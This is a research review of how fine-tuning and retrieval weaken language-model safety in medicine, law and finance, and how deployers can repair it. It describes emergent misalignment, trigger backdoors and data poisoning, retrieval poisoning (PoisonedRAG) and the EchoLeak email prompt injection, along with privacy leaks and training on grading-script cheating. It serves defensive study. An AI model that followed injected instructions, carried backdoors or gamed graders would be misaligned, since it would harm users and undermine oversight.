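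Training a model on flawed professional advice misaligns it as flawed code does, and often more strongly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became misaligned when trained on wrong answers from any of the fields, but not when trained on the correct answers. One model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme as ways to make quick money.

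Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which excluded absurd answers as incoherent, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them. But human reviewers are also more likely to miss subtle errors.

Betley and colleagues describe another team's work, in which training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

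Small models are less vulnerable than large ones to training on insecure code, but bad advice can still misalign them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who mainly studied deliberate attacks, warn in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger models may be easier to poison. Larger models also seem more vulnerable to accidental damage. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Insecure code consistently misaligned only two of them, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, although it changed the larger ones more.

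Their test asks about harm and human safety, which overlaps with reckless medical advice, so some of the measured change may just be the trained behaviour. Seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on TruthfulQA, which is better evidence that the damage spread. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar spread in a small model, OLMo 3 7B, which gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time until the researchers trained it on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. After training on the career advice, it did worst on questions about safety and harm, but it also gave misaligned answers about everyday relationships and its view of the world.

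### Models without safety tuning

Starting with a weakly safety-tuned model does not seem to avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on wrong advice then misaligned it about as much as it did the ordinary GPT-4o. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-tuned one.

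Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers in a pretrained model than in its chat version after training both on insecure code. But the pretrained model replied to everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task, where malicious answers are hard to distinguish from the insecure code it had learned to write.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to suggest the opposite, because models that started out better aligned lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60). But a better-aligned model has more alignment to lose, and they caution that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The correlation gives no reason to think that a weak model would end up safer than a strong one.

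### How much bad data it takes

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on thousands of answers, a few of them outdated, is unlikely to end up with a malicious assistant. Betley and colleagues report that in Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed data, insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the examples to cause misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on datasets that were half ordinary chat and half bad medical, financial or sports advice. Only one of the six resulting models, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, became clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18%.

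Most of these datasets are also artificial, with bad answers deliberately generated by a language model. When Wang and colleagues trained models on wrong answers written by people, the models became broadly misaligned only if training had made them slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Paramkusham's deliberately altered data hardly changed refusals, but the test did not cover malicious answers to ordinary questions.

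However, a model that shows no misalignment on general questions may still show it in specific contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the set, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. It also gave no harmful answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

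The effect was larger when insecure code was mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. But when asked to format its answer like Python code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. This matters for professional assistants because, if the bad examples were about medicine, the bad behaviour may be triggered by the ordinary medical questions that a hospital's users ask all day.

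The same problem affects attempts to repair a model with more training. Wang and colleagues report that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the code in their earlier training data.

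### When adding clean data makes things worse

Clean data can strengthen a hidden fault. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German words. Every request for a list mentioned a user called Michael. A second copy of Qwen trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the trained model answered 72% of Michael's conversational questions in German, and none of anyone else's.

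Their explanation treats the learned habit as the sum of two parts:

habit = *a* × task + *b* × trigger

In the researchers' model, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) each have the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, with weights *a* and *b* respectively. Every poisoned example contains both, so these examples require only that *a* + *b* = 1. A preference for small weights then gives most of the effect to the task. A conversational question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the habit hardly shows. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, which pushes *a* towards 0 and therefore *b* towards 1.

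The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on examples of cheating on a grading script, each with an instruction to care only about passing the script. Training on these examples alone left the misalignment rate under that instruction at about 7%, the same as before training. Replacing 80% of them with clean examples that had a normal instruction raised the rate to 15.7%.

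The bad examples need a recognisable feature that the clean ones lack, and removing the name Michael made the German effect disappear. Professional data could have such a feature by accident, for instance if one contractor wrote all the bad answers with a distinctive template. A bank that tested that contractor's batch separately might find nothing wrong with it.

### Stopping training early

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that deployers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training before it appears. In experiments that fine-tuned models on insecure code, this worked in five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, and the models kept at least 90% of what they had learned about the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task before its alignment changed measurably.

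With reckless medical advice, early stopping never worked at that level. The models became misaligned after learning, on average, 39% of the task. Betley and colleagues are also doubtful about early stopping in general, because the Qwen model they studied kept improving at writing insecure code after its misalignment began to rise.

In all of these experiments, the task was to produce bad code or bad advice, so keeping 90% of that skill would not help a hospital. A hospital needs to know whether stopping early would let a model learn from thousands of good answers without picking up the effects of a few bad ones, and the two experiments don't test that.

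### Planting falsehoods in training data

An attacker may add bad data on purpose. Alber and colleagues (2025) studied this by adding medical misinformation to a language model's training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, corrupting 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8% without changing the model's scores on standard benchmarks. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the team as saying that it replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5.

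A hospital can't inspect the pretraining data of a model it downloads, so it would inherit this fault whether it used fine-tuning or retrieval. But it can check the model's output. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reports that a program comparing a model's statements with a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the program's precision as 81.3%, so almost one in five of its warnings was false.

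An attacker may need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase, a hidden fault called a backdoor. One hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

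The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a fault that would worry a deployer more. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

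Clarke and colleagues' training sets contained equal numbers of harmful requests with refusals and poisoned requests with harmful answers. They say this contrast should help a model learn the trigger, so an attacker might need more poisoned examples if the target's training data has no such refusals. The study also leaves open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive later safety tuning. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

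A few poisoned examples can bias a model fine-tuned on a small training set. *PoisonForge* (2026) planted biases that appear only in chosen tasks, using 10 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models, and more than 70% of the time on 11 of them under the worst conditions. The bias appeared 0.47% of the time on other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within a point of the original. ABN AMRO's assistant had about 1,600 training examples, so 10 would be less than 1% of them. A planted bias towards one investment product could go unnoticed in a set of that size unless someone tested the assistant's advice for it.

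### Text about fraud and hacking

Some harmless professional text closely resembles harmful text. For example, a bank's security team may want to train a model on descriptions of malware or attacks so that it can recognise them. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters after training on this kind of material, and all four became less safe. One of the tests was prompt injection, in which someone inserts their own instructions into the text a model reads. Mistral 7B's failure rate on it rose from 9.1% to 68.7%.

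That is much more than the 3-point rise in jailbreak success that Pandey and colleagues found after cybersecurity training. The models, data and attacks were all different, so the subject of the data alone doesn't predict the damage. The Mistral result is particularly concerning for anyone planning to add retrieval to a fine-tuned model, because retrieved documents can carry an outsider's instructions into the model.

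### Personal details in training data

Customer messages are an obvious source of training data for a support assistant, but they are full of names, addresses and booking numbers. Choudhari and Singh, in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, trained open chat models with up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service. They compared data with the personal details left in, data with them removed, and data with them left in but the roles in the exchange swapped.

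The average rate of strong refusals on SORRY-Bench fell from 42.6% before training to below 10% afterwards. The damage was worst when the data included personal details. In those runs, more than 10% of responses were harmful and also leaked such details. The models also revealed identifiers when answering philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals.

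This is one of the most relevant results for deployers because the data came from a real service, not a public collection of exam questions or everyday instructions. The models gave strong refusals less than half the time before training, and training on harmless customer support clearly weakened their refusals further. Choudhari and Singh call removing personal details a "first-order safety intervention". Their results support removing these details both for privacy and to limit the damage to refusals. Removing them was not enough to keep refusals intact, however, since training on data without personal details also weakened refusals.

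A model may memorise personal details during training and reveal them long afterwards. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tested whether someone who knows a person's name can get a fine-tuned model to supply other facts about them, such as a date of birth or city. Fine-tuning made this easier, and the effect generally grew with model size. Llama models revealed more dates of birth, and Qwen models revealed more cities. The effect also appeared in a version of Google's Gemini accessible only through an online service, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent it.

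*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models can memorise details that appear only in the training inputs, even though the usual loss is computed only on the answers. A clinic's model could therefore leak facts from a patient's question even if every training answer leaves them out. Small, specialised datasets may reduce this risk, but they don't remove it. Of the four remedies the study compared, differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence training, sometimes reduced leakage the most, but it was unstable and often made the model less useful.

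Fine-tuning can also make a model share private information inappropriately, even when that information was not in its training data. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied *contextual privacy*, the ability to judge which details are appropriate to share in a situation. After fine-tuning on harmless data, models passed personal information to software tools that didn't need it and carried details from one conversation into another. The training data that caused this included emotional conversations, data that rewarded helpfulness, and code that printed its internal variables for debugging. They found the effect in six models, which still did well on standard safety and ability tests.

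### False documents in the collection

With retrieval, an attacker can change an answer without altering the model. The attacker plants a text that the search program will find for a chosen question and that will lead the model to give the attacker's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five such texts per question to a collection of almost 2.7 million passages, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions. The attacker did not need to see the other documents, query the model or know which search program the system used.

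The attack produces wrong advice rather than compliance with harmful requests. For example, a user might read that a healthy company is facing bankruptcy. The attack works only on questions the attacker chose in advance, so the 97% success rate does not mean that five texts corrupted almost the whole system. But an attacker who wanted to affect medical advice could easily guess many of the questions patients ask.

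Zou and colleagues tried several defences, including rewording the question and searching for passages with unusual language, and none was sufficient. Later attacks made the planted texts more natural. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) used one document per question. When ten people with experience in language research looked for suspicious texts, they flagged 14.7% of the *SilentRetrieval* documents, compared with 56.7% of those made with the *PoisonedRAG* method.

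The newer attack became less successful as the collection grew, because each planted document competed with more documents in the search. This is a concern for professional deployers, whose collections are often small. ABN AMRO's collection has about 18,000 passages, and its assistant reads only three for each question, so one false passage could supply a third of the evidence.

Planted texts are hard to spot, even for people with medical training. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two PhD candidates in medicine tried to find the false texts among 200 medical ones. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of false texts they found with the share of texts they flagged that were false. The average score was 0.49 with 20 false texts in the pool and 0.09 with two. Two volunteers are a very small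 sample, and practising specialists might do better in their own field. A hospital would still be unwise to rely on someone reading through its collection to find false texts, particularly as the main attack used a poisoning rate below 1%.

### Hidden instructions and private records

A document can also contain instructions for the model instead of a false fact. This form of prompt injection works because documents and instructions reach the model in a single prompt. Zou and colleagues point out that such an attack on a retrieval system fails unless the search selects the document, and that text that reads like a command is easier to detect than a false statement. The five methods they compared with their own each succeeded less than 70% of the time on the same questions.

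A deployed retrieval system can still be vulnerable. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from an organisation's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and send internal information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

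EchoLeak combined two risks, because the collection accepted text from outsiders and also contained private records. Private records are a risk even without an attacker's document, because the model can repeat retrieved passages to whoever asked. Telling the model to keep some passages confidential is weak protection, for the same reason that telling it to use only the documents is. It is safer for the search program to check what a user may read before it retrieves anything, because the model can't reveal a passage it never received.

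Goel and colleagues' findings make this check more important in a system that uses both fine-tuning and retrieval. If fine-tuning makes a model worse at judging what should stay private, the model may reveal retrieved details that it would previously have withheld.

### Who can tamper, and who can undo it

| | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Who can tamper | Anyone who writes or supplies training examples | Anyone who can add or edit a document, including outsiders if the system reads email or web pages |
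| Items needed | As few as 10 in a small training set | One to five per chosen question |
| What they can affect | Potentially any answer, or only those with a trigger | Answers for which the search finds the planted text |
| How to find the fault | Test the model's behaviour, possibly without knowing the trigger | Check which passages the model received |
| How to remove it | Return to a clean model and retrain | Delete the document and update the search index |
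| Who may see private data | Potentially anyone who can question the model | Only permitted users, if the search enforces access rules |

Retrieval is usually easier to attack than fine-tuning, because documents arrive continually and from more people than training examples do. A bank may train its model once a year under close supervision but add new documents every day. However, an attacker who wants to change many different answers through retrieval has to add more documents, while a few poisoned training examples can change how the model handles a whole type of task.

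Errors from bad data are much easier to fix with retrieval than with fine-tuning. If a customer complains about a false answer, the bank can look up the passages behind it and delete the bad one, provided it kept a record of them. In a fine-tuned model, no single weight contains the false advice. The bank can detach a LoRA add-on and go back to its starting model, but then it loses everything else the add-on taught. The bank also has to find the bad examples before it trains a new add-on, and Clarke and colleagues' results show why checking each batch separately may not be enough.

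The difference matters most for private data. A search program can show a patient's record to her doctor and withhold it from the billing department. A model that has memorised the record cannot reliably do the same, because both departments use the same weights. A hospital whose assistant needs patient records therefore has good reason to keep them in a collection with strict access rules and out of the training data.

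## Trials of adding or restoring safe behaviour

A deployer that finds its adapted model complying with harmful requests can try to repair it. Methods that restore safe behaviour copy refusals from a model that already has them, usually the safety-tuned starting model. Methods that add safe behaviour train the model to refuse, or use a second model or a filter to make up for missing refusals. A deployer that began with a weakly safety-tuned model has to rely on adding safe behaviour, because its starting model has few refusals to copy.

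Adding or restoring safe behaviour can make a model less accurate or make it refuse harmless questions, known as over-refusal. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so the model also needs to be tested on harmless questions, preferably ones that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about the fatal dose of a drug.

### Copying refusals from the starting model

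Chhabra and colleagues developed SPECTRA, which edits a fine-tuned model's weights without further training. It strengthens the refusal direction, the internal signal associated with refusing, in three steps:

1. Compare the starting model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find its refusal direction, *r*.
2. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model. For a chosen weight matrix *W*, find the few directions that account for most of its output on these prompts. The projection *Π* keeps only the part of an output that lies along them.
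3. Replace the matrix with *W*′ = *W* + *α* *r* *r*ᵀ *Π* *W*, where *α* sets the strength of the edit.

For an input *x*, the matrix used to produce *h* = *Wx*. It now produces

*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*r*ᵀ*Πh*) *r*

The bracket measures how far the output already points towards refusal, counting only the directions that harmful prompts use. It should be large for a harmful request, so the edit adds more of *r*, and near zero for an ordinary question, so the output hardly changes. The edit amplifies an existing signal, so it would do little for a model in which harmful requests don't produce that signal.

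The starting model's direction also worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In a test of a simpler version of the edit on a medical Llama-2, an automated jailbreak called GCG succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% after an edit with the medical model's own direction, and 4% after one with the starting model's.

The full method gave these results on five published models. The last two columns cover harmful requests in each model's own field (medicine, law or finance).

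| Model | GCG jailbreak, before | After | Harmful requests in its field, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31% | 6% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2, legal | 66% | 43% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2, financial | 62% | 47% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36% | 0% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, financial | 66% | 1% | 71.8% | 7.0% |

The financial Gemma model complied with 102 of 142 harmful financial requests before the repair and 10 afterwards. The financial Llama model's count fell only from 12 to 10, and one of the other jailbreaks worked as often as before.

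The repair had little effect on accuracy in most cases. Scores on questions from the model's own field rose or fell by at most about 3 points. The financial Gemma model's score on a general reading test fell by 5 points.

The edit by Chhabra and colleagues changed over-refusal on 1,000 everyday Alpaca instructions by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, while five competing methods raised it by 7.5 to 94 points on average. However, few Alpaca instructions sound dangerous, so this test would not reveal whether a toxicologist's question activates the same directions as a poisoner's. The researchers also tuned the edit's strength separately for each model, so another deployer can't simply reuse their settings.

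### A clinical assistant and a loan adviser

*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library that lets deployers compare dozens of repair methods on the same tests. In one trial, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors reduced the share of HarmBench requests it refused from 87.0% to 57.5%. The fine-tuned model began answering questions such as how to make illegal drugs.

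The simplest repair they tried adds a difference between two sets of weights:

repaired = fine-tuned + *α* × (safe reference − starting model)

SafeMerge, a more selective method, adjusts only the layers that have moved away from the safe reference.

| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
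| Weight addition, *α* = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

Each repair took less than five seconds and recovered about half of the lost HarmBench refusals. The results depended heavily on how strongly the repair was applied. At full strength, weight addition left the assistant refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and cut its exam score to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

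SafeMerge raised refusals of ordinary instructions by 11 to 19 points when Chhabra and colleagues applied it to their five models. The table shows almost no downside to the method because it leaves out over-refusal. A clinic that checked only exam scores would not notice the increase.

In a second trial, the starting model lacked the safety a deployer needs. Seth and colleagues trained it on 1,035 loan decisions to make a credit-risk assistant. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that invited illegal discrimination in lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and 96% of its responses used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision.

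Repairing the weights and then steering the model's activations raised general refusals to 97.5%, above their original level. Refusals of the discriminatory prompts returned only to 8.3%, and 83% of responses still used protected characteristics, compared with 67% for the starting model. The percentages are consistent with a test of 24 prompts, so the recovery would amount to two refusals. The starting model had hardly refused these prompts, so there was little fair-lending behaviour to copy from it.

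A weakly safety-tuned starting model complies with almost every harmful request. SPECTRA would have no reliable refusal direction to take from it, and moving the weights back towards it would restore a model that complies. SafeTune made its safe reference by giving the starting model extra preference training, and in principle a deployer could do the same with a weak model. The safety would then come from the new training, and copying would only transfer it to the domain model. Neither paper tested its method on a starting model that was weak from the beginning.

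### Protecting refusals during training

A deployer that controls the fine-tuning can try to limit the damage to safety during training. SafeGrad does this by changing the training updates. Seth and colleagues compared it with two repairs made after training. One of these, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains the fine-tuned model to make harmful answers less likely. The table shows average refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests.

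| Model and training data | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Weight addition | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to a weakly safety-tuned model. After training on code, Llama-3.2-3B refused fewer than one in seven harmful requests, and NPO raised that to almost all of them. NPO needs examples of harmful answers but not a safe parent model, so a deployer can also use it on a model that never refused. However, the Llama model had been safety-tuned before the code training and may have kept much of what it learned, so NPO could work less well on a model that had not.

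Refusal rates above the starting model's 80% may not be an improvement because, as Seth and colleagues caution, the average does not distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the methods mean little. Usefulness varied widely. SafeGrad, or its close competitor Vaccine, raised the legal model's score on professional law questions by 10 points, while another repair method reduced a model's score on school maths to zero.

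Another option is to choose training examples that disturb the model less. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, treat this as a budgeting problem. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on the target task and *F* measure how strongly each change in the weights alters the model's answers to a set of reference prompts. The method looks for the weight change Δ*θ* that achieves the

largest −*g*ᵀΔ*θ*, subject to ½ Δ*θ*ᵀ*F*Δ*θ* ≤ *ρ*

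and to a limit on the size of Δ*θ*. The first expression is the expected gain on the task, and *ρ* is the amount of unwanted change the deployer will accept. When both limits bind, the best change is proportional to −(*F* + *α**I*)⁻¹*g*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *α* is a constant set by the limits. It follows the task gradient but shrinks the parts that would most alter the reference answers. The program then picks the training examples whose combined effect comes closest to this change.

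In the medical trial, the method chose 500 of 2,000 exam questions. The model lost 3.8 points on TruthfulQA, compared with 6.9 points with randomly chosen examples, but it also gained less on a separate medical exam (1.5 points instead of 3.3). The researchers found that 77% of the candidate examples pulled the model both towards better medical answers and in directions that affected the reference prompts, so a large medical gain without side effects was hardly possible.

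Jung and colleagues measured truthfulness and social bias in this trial, but not refusals. A hospital could include harmful requests among the reference prompts, but the selected data would tend to preserve the starting model's behaviour on them, even if that model complied.

### Training on refusals

The most direct way to add refusals is to mix examples of them into the domain data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse* showed that safety examples can teach a pretrained model to refuse, but later training on Alpaca undid much of the gain. Safety examples therefore probably need to be added during or after domain training.

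The choice of safety data matters as much as the decision to include some. Paramkusham mixed domain examples with preferred answers from the general preference dataset HH-RLHF, a method known as replay. For the two safety-tuned models, the non-refusal rate was on average 0.096 higher with replay than with ordinary fine-tuning. The increase was largest for Gemma-2 2B, which had a non-refusal rate of 0.043 after ordinary training on financial data. With replay, three runs that differed only in their random seed gave 0.020, 0.150 and 0.695 (4, 30 and 139 unrefused requests out of 200), so a bank that saw only the first run would have concluded that replay worked.

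The likely cause is that these answers are mostly helpful replies. A LoRA add-on trained only on them raised Gemma-2's non-refusal rate from 0.015 to 0.245. The legal and financial replay runs also used over four times as many domain examples as the ordinary runs, which could explain some of the damage in those two domains. But the medical replay runs used the same number as the ordinary runs, and Gemma-2's rate still rose by 0.447, the largest increase. TinyLlama became slightly safer with the same data, so general preference data may help a weak model a little while harming a strong one.

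Adding the safety add-on to the finished domain add-on had almost no effect on refusals in the two safety-tuned models (+0.013), but it cost Gemma-2 another 0.038 on TruthfulQA. The details of the merge were important. With *d* for domain, *s* for safety and the scaling constants left out, the intended sum at half strength is

*B*_d*A*_d + 0.5 *B*_s*A*_s

An earlier version of the program merged the thin matrices separately, which gives

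(*B*_d + 0.5 *B*_s)(*A*_d + 0.5 *A*_s) = *B*_d*A*_d + 0.5(*B*_d*A*_s + *B*_s*A*_d) + 0.25 *B*_s*A*_s

This halves the intended safety contribution and introduces two mixed terms that no training produced. The faulty merge raised the non-refusal rate by 0.091.

Preference training also uses the rejected answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of it, the loss for each pair of answers is

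loss = −log *σ*(*β* × margin)

The margin measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than a reference model does, *β* is a constant, and *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A margin of zero gives a loss of −log ½, or about 0.693. In Paramkusham's experiment, the loss stayed at about 0.693 throughout, and the model favoured the preferred answer only 51.5% of the time. DPO left refusals unchanged there because the model had learned almost nothing, so the result is only weak evidence against preference training in general. Seth and colleagues used DPO on the same dataset to make the safe reference that partly repaired their clinical assistant.

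MedSafetyBench pairs harmful medical requests with safe answers, so developers can use it for both training and testing. Han and colleagues found that training on it made medical models safer on the benchmark while largely preserving their medical knowledge. To check whether a trained model wrongly refuses clinicians, a hospital would still need a separate set of legitimate questions that sound alarming. Law and finance have no benchmark as well established as MedSafetyBench.

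### Steering by another model

A second, safer model can guide a specialised model while it writes, without any change to the specialised model's weights. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, propose a method called CREST that works even if the two models come from different developers. It first runs 100 prompts through both models and fits a matrix *M* that converts the guide's activations into the specialised model's. For each request it then takes these steps:

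1. The specialised model writes the first few tokens of its answer.
2. The program compares its activations with those from known safe and unsafe answers. If they look safe, the model continues as normal.
3. If they look unsafe, the program calculates a direction *d* from the guide that points towards a safe answer. For the next 50 tokens it changes the specialised model's activations from *h* to *h* + *α* *s* *M* *d*, where *α* grows with the apparent danger and *s* is the usual size of the activations.

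With Llama-3.1-8B as the guide, a coding model's rate of insecure code fell from 18% to 14%, and a maths model's safe-response rate on XSTest rose from 92% to 96%. Steering hardly changed scores on coding, maths and medical questions, but answers took 1.3 times as long.

The medical result is of little use to a hospital because the model tested, MedGemma 1.5 4B, already refused 99% of unsafe medical requests. The trial could show only that steering did no harm. The method would be most useful for a weakly safety-tuned model, because the guide supplies the safe direction. But the detection step relies on the specialised model's own activations, which may not separate safe from unsafe answers well if that model never learned to refuse.

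Older methods let the guide model influence each token directly, which can badly reduce performance on specialised tasks. In one test, a maths model's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7% when Qwen3-8B guided it. The maths model often reached the right answer, but the guide kept it writing after it would have stopped, and the scoring program picked up a later number.

### Filters for questions and answers

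A filter checks the user's question, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. It works independently of the main model's safety tuning, so it is an obvious choice when that tuning is weak. Its value depends on whether it detects the harms that matter in the deployer's field.

Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, tested four general-purpose filters at the financial data company Bloomberg. Their data included 5,898 unsafe questions and 772 unsafe answers from exercises in which staff tried to make the company's question-answering systems misbehave. They also ran the filters on 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should block.

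| Filter | Unsafe questions caught | Unsafe answers caught | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, with financial risks described | 23% | 13% | 5.2% |
| ShieldGemma, with financial risks described | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

With their standard instructions, the filters rarely flagged harmless questions but missed at least 78% of the unsafe ones. Adding descriptions of financial risks to the instructions helped ShieldGemma catch more, but it then flagged about a third of harmless questions. At these rates, if a bank received 10,000 questions, 100 of them unsafe, Llama Guard 3 with its standard instructions would catch 22 unsafe questions and block about 20 harmless ones. ShieldGemma with the added risk descriptions would catch 35 and block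 about 3,250.

"Unsafe" here includes irrelevant questions and requests for investment recommendations, such as whether to buy a particular fund today, which general filters are not designed to stop. On financial misconduct, which is closer to harmful compliance, the standard filters did better but still caught only 16% to 43% of the questions. None of the filters caught a question asking which documents would help keep a compliance failure out of a quarterly disclosure. Newer filters may do better, but a bank would have to test them against its own risks.

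Fine-tuning a filter on a bank's own material can stop it from refusing harmful prompts. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three filter models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. IBM's filter, Granite Guardian, refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before the training and none afterwards. WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one.

The test is small, and it counts refusal phrases even though filters normally label text. Alpaca also trains a model to follow instructions, so training on correctly labelled financial questions might do much less damage. After training, Granite Guardian neither refused nor helped with any of the prompts, and its output was incoherent. Blocking every request for which the filter returns no valid label would stop the harmful prompts, but also legitimate ones. When Hossain and colleagues added a penalty that kept the filter's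 safety-related activations close to their original values, Granite Guardian still refused 15 of the 20 prompts after training.

Retrieved passages also mislead some filters much more often than others. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the five that She and colleagues tested on harmful questions. Adding the passages to its prompt changed 24% of its verdicts, and about nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong. Asking the largest model to reason for longer reduced the share of verdicts it changed by only about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Keeping the passages out of the filter's prompt avoids the problem without extra computation, but it also loses the corrections they made to some false alarms on harmless questions.

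### Instructions and retrieved documents

In Nakao and Takemoto's hospital-robot test, a written safety instruction, the easiest remedy to apply, barely helped the least safe models and made MedGemma 4B almost unusable.

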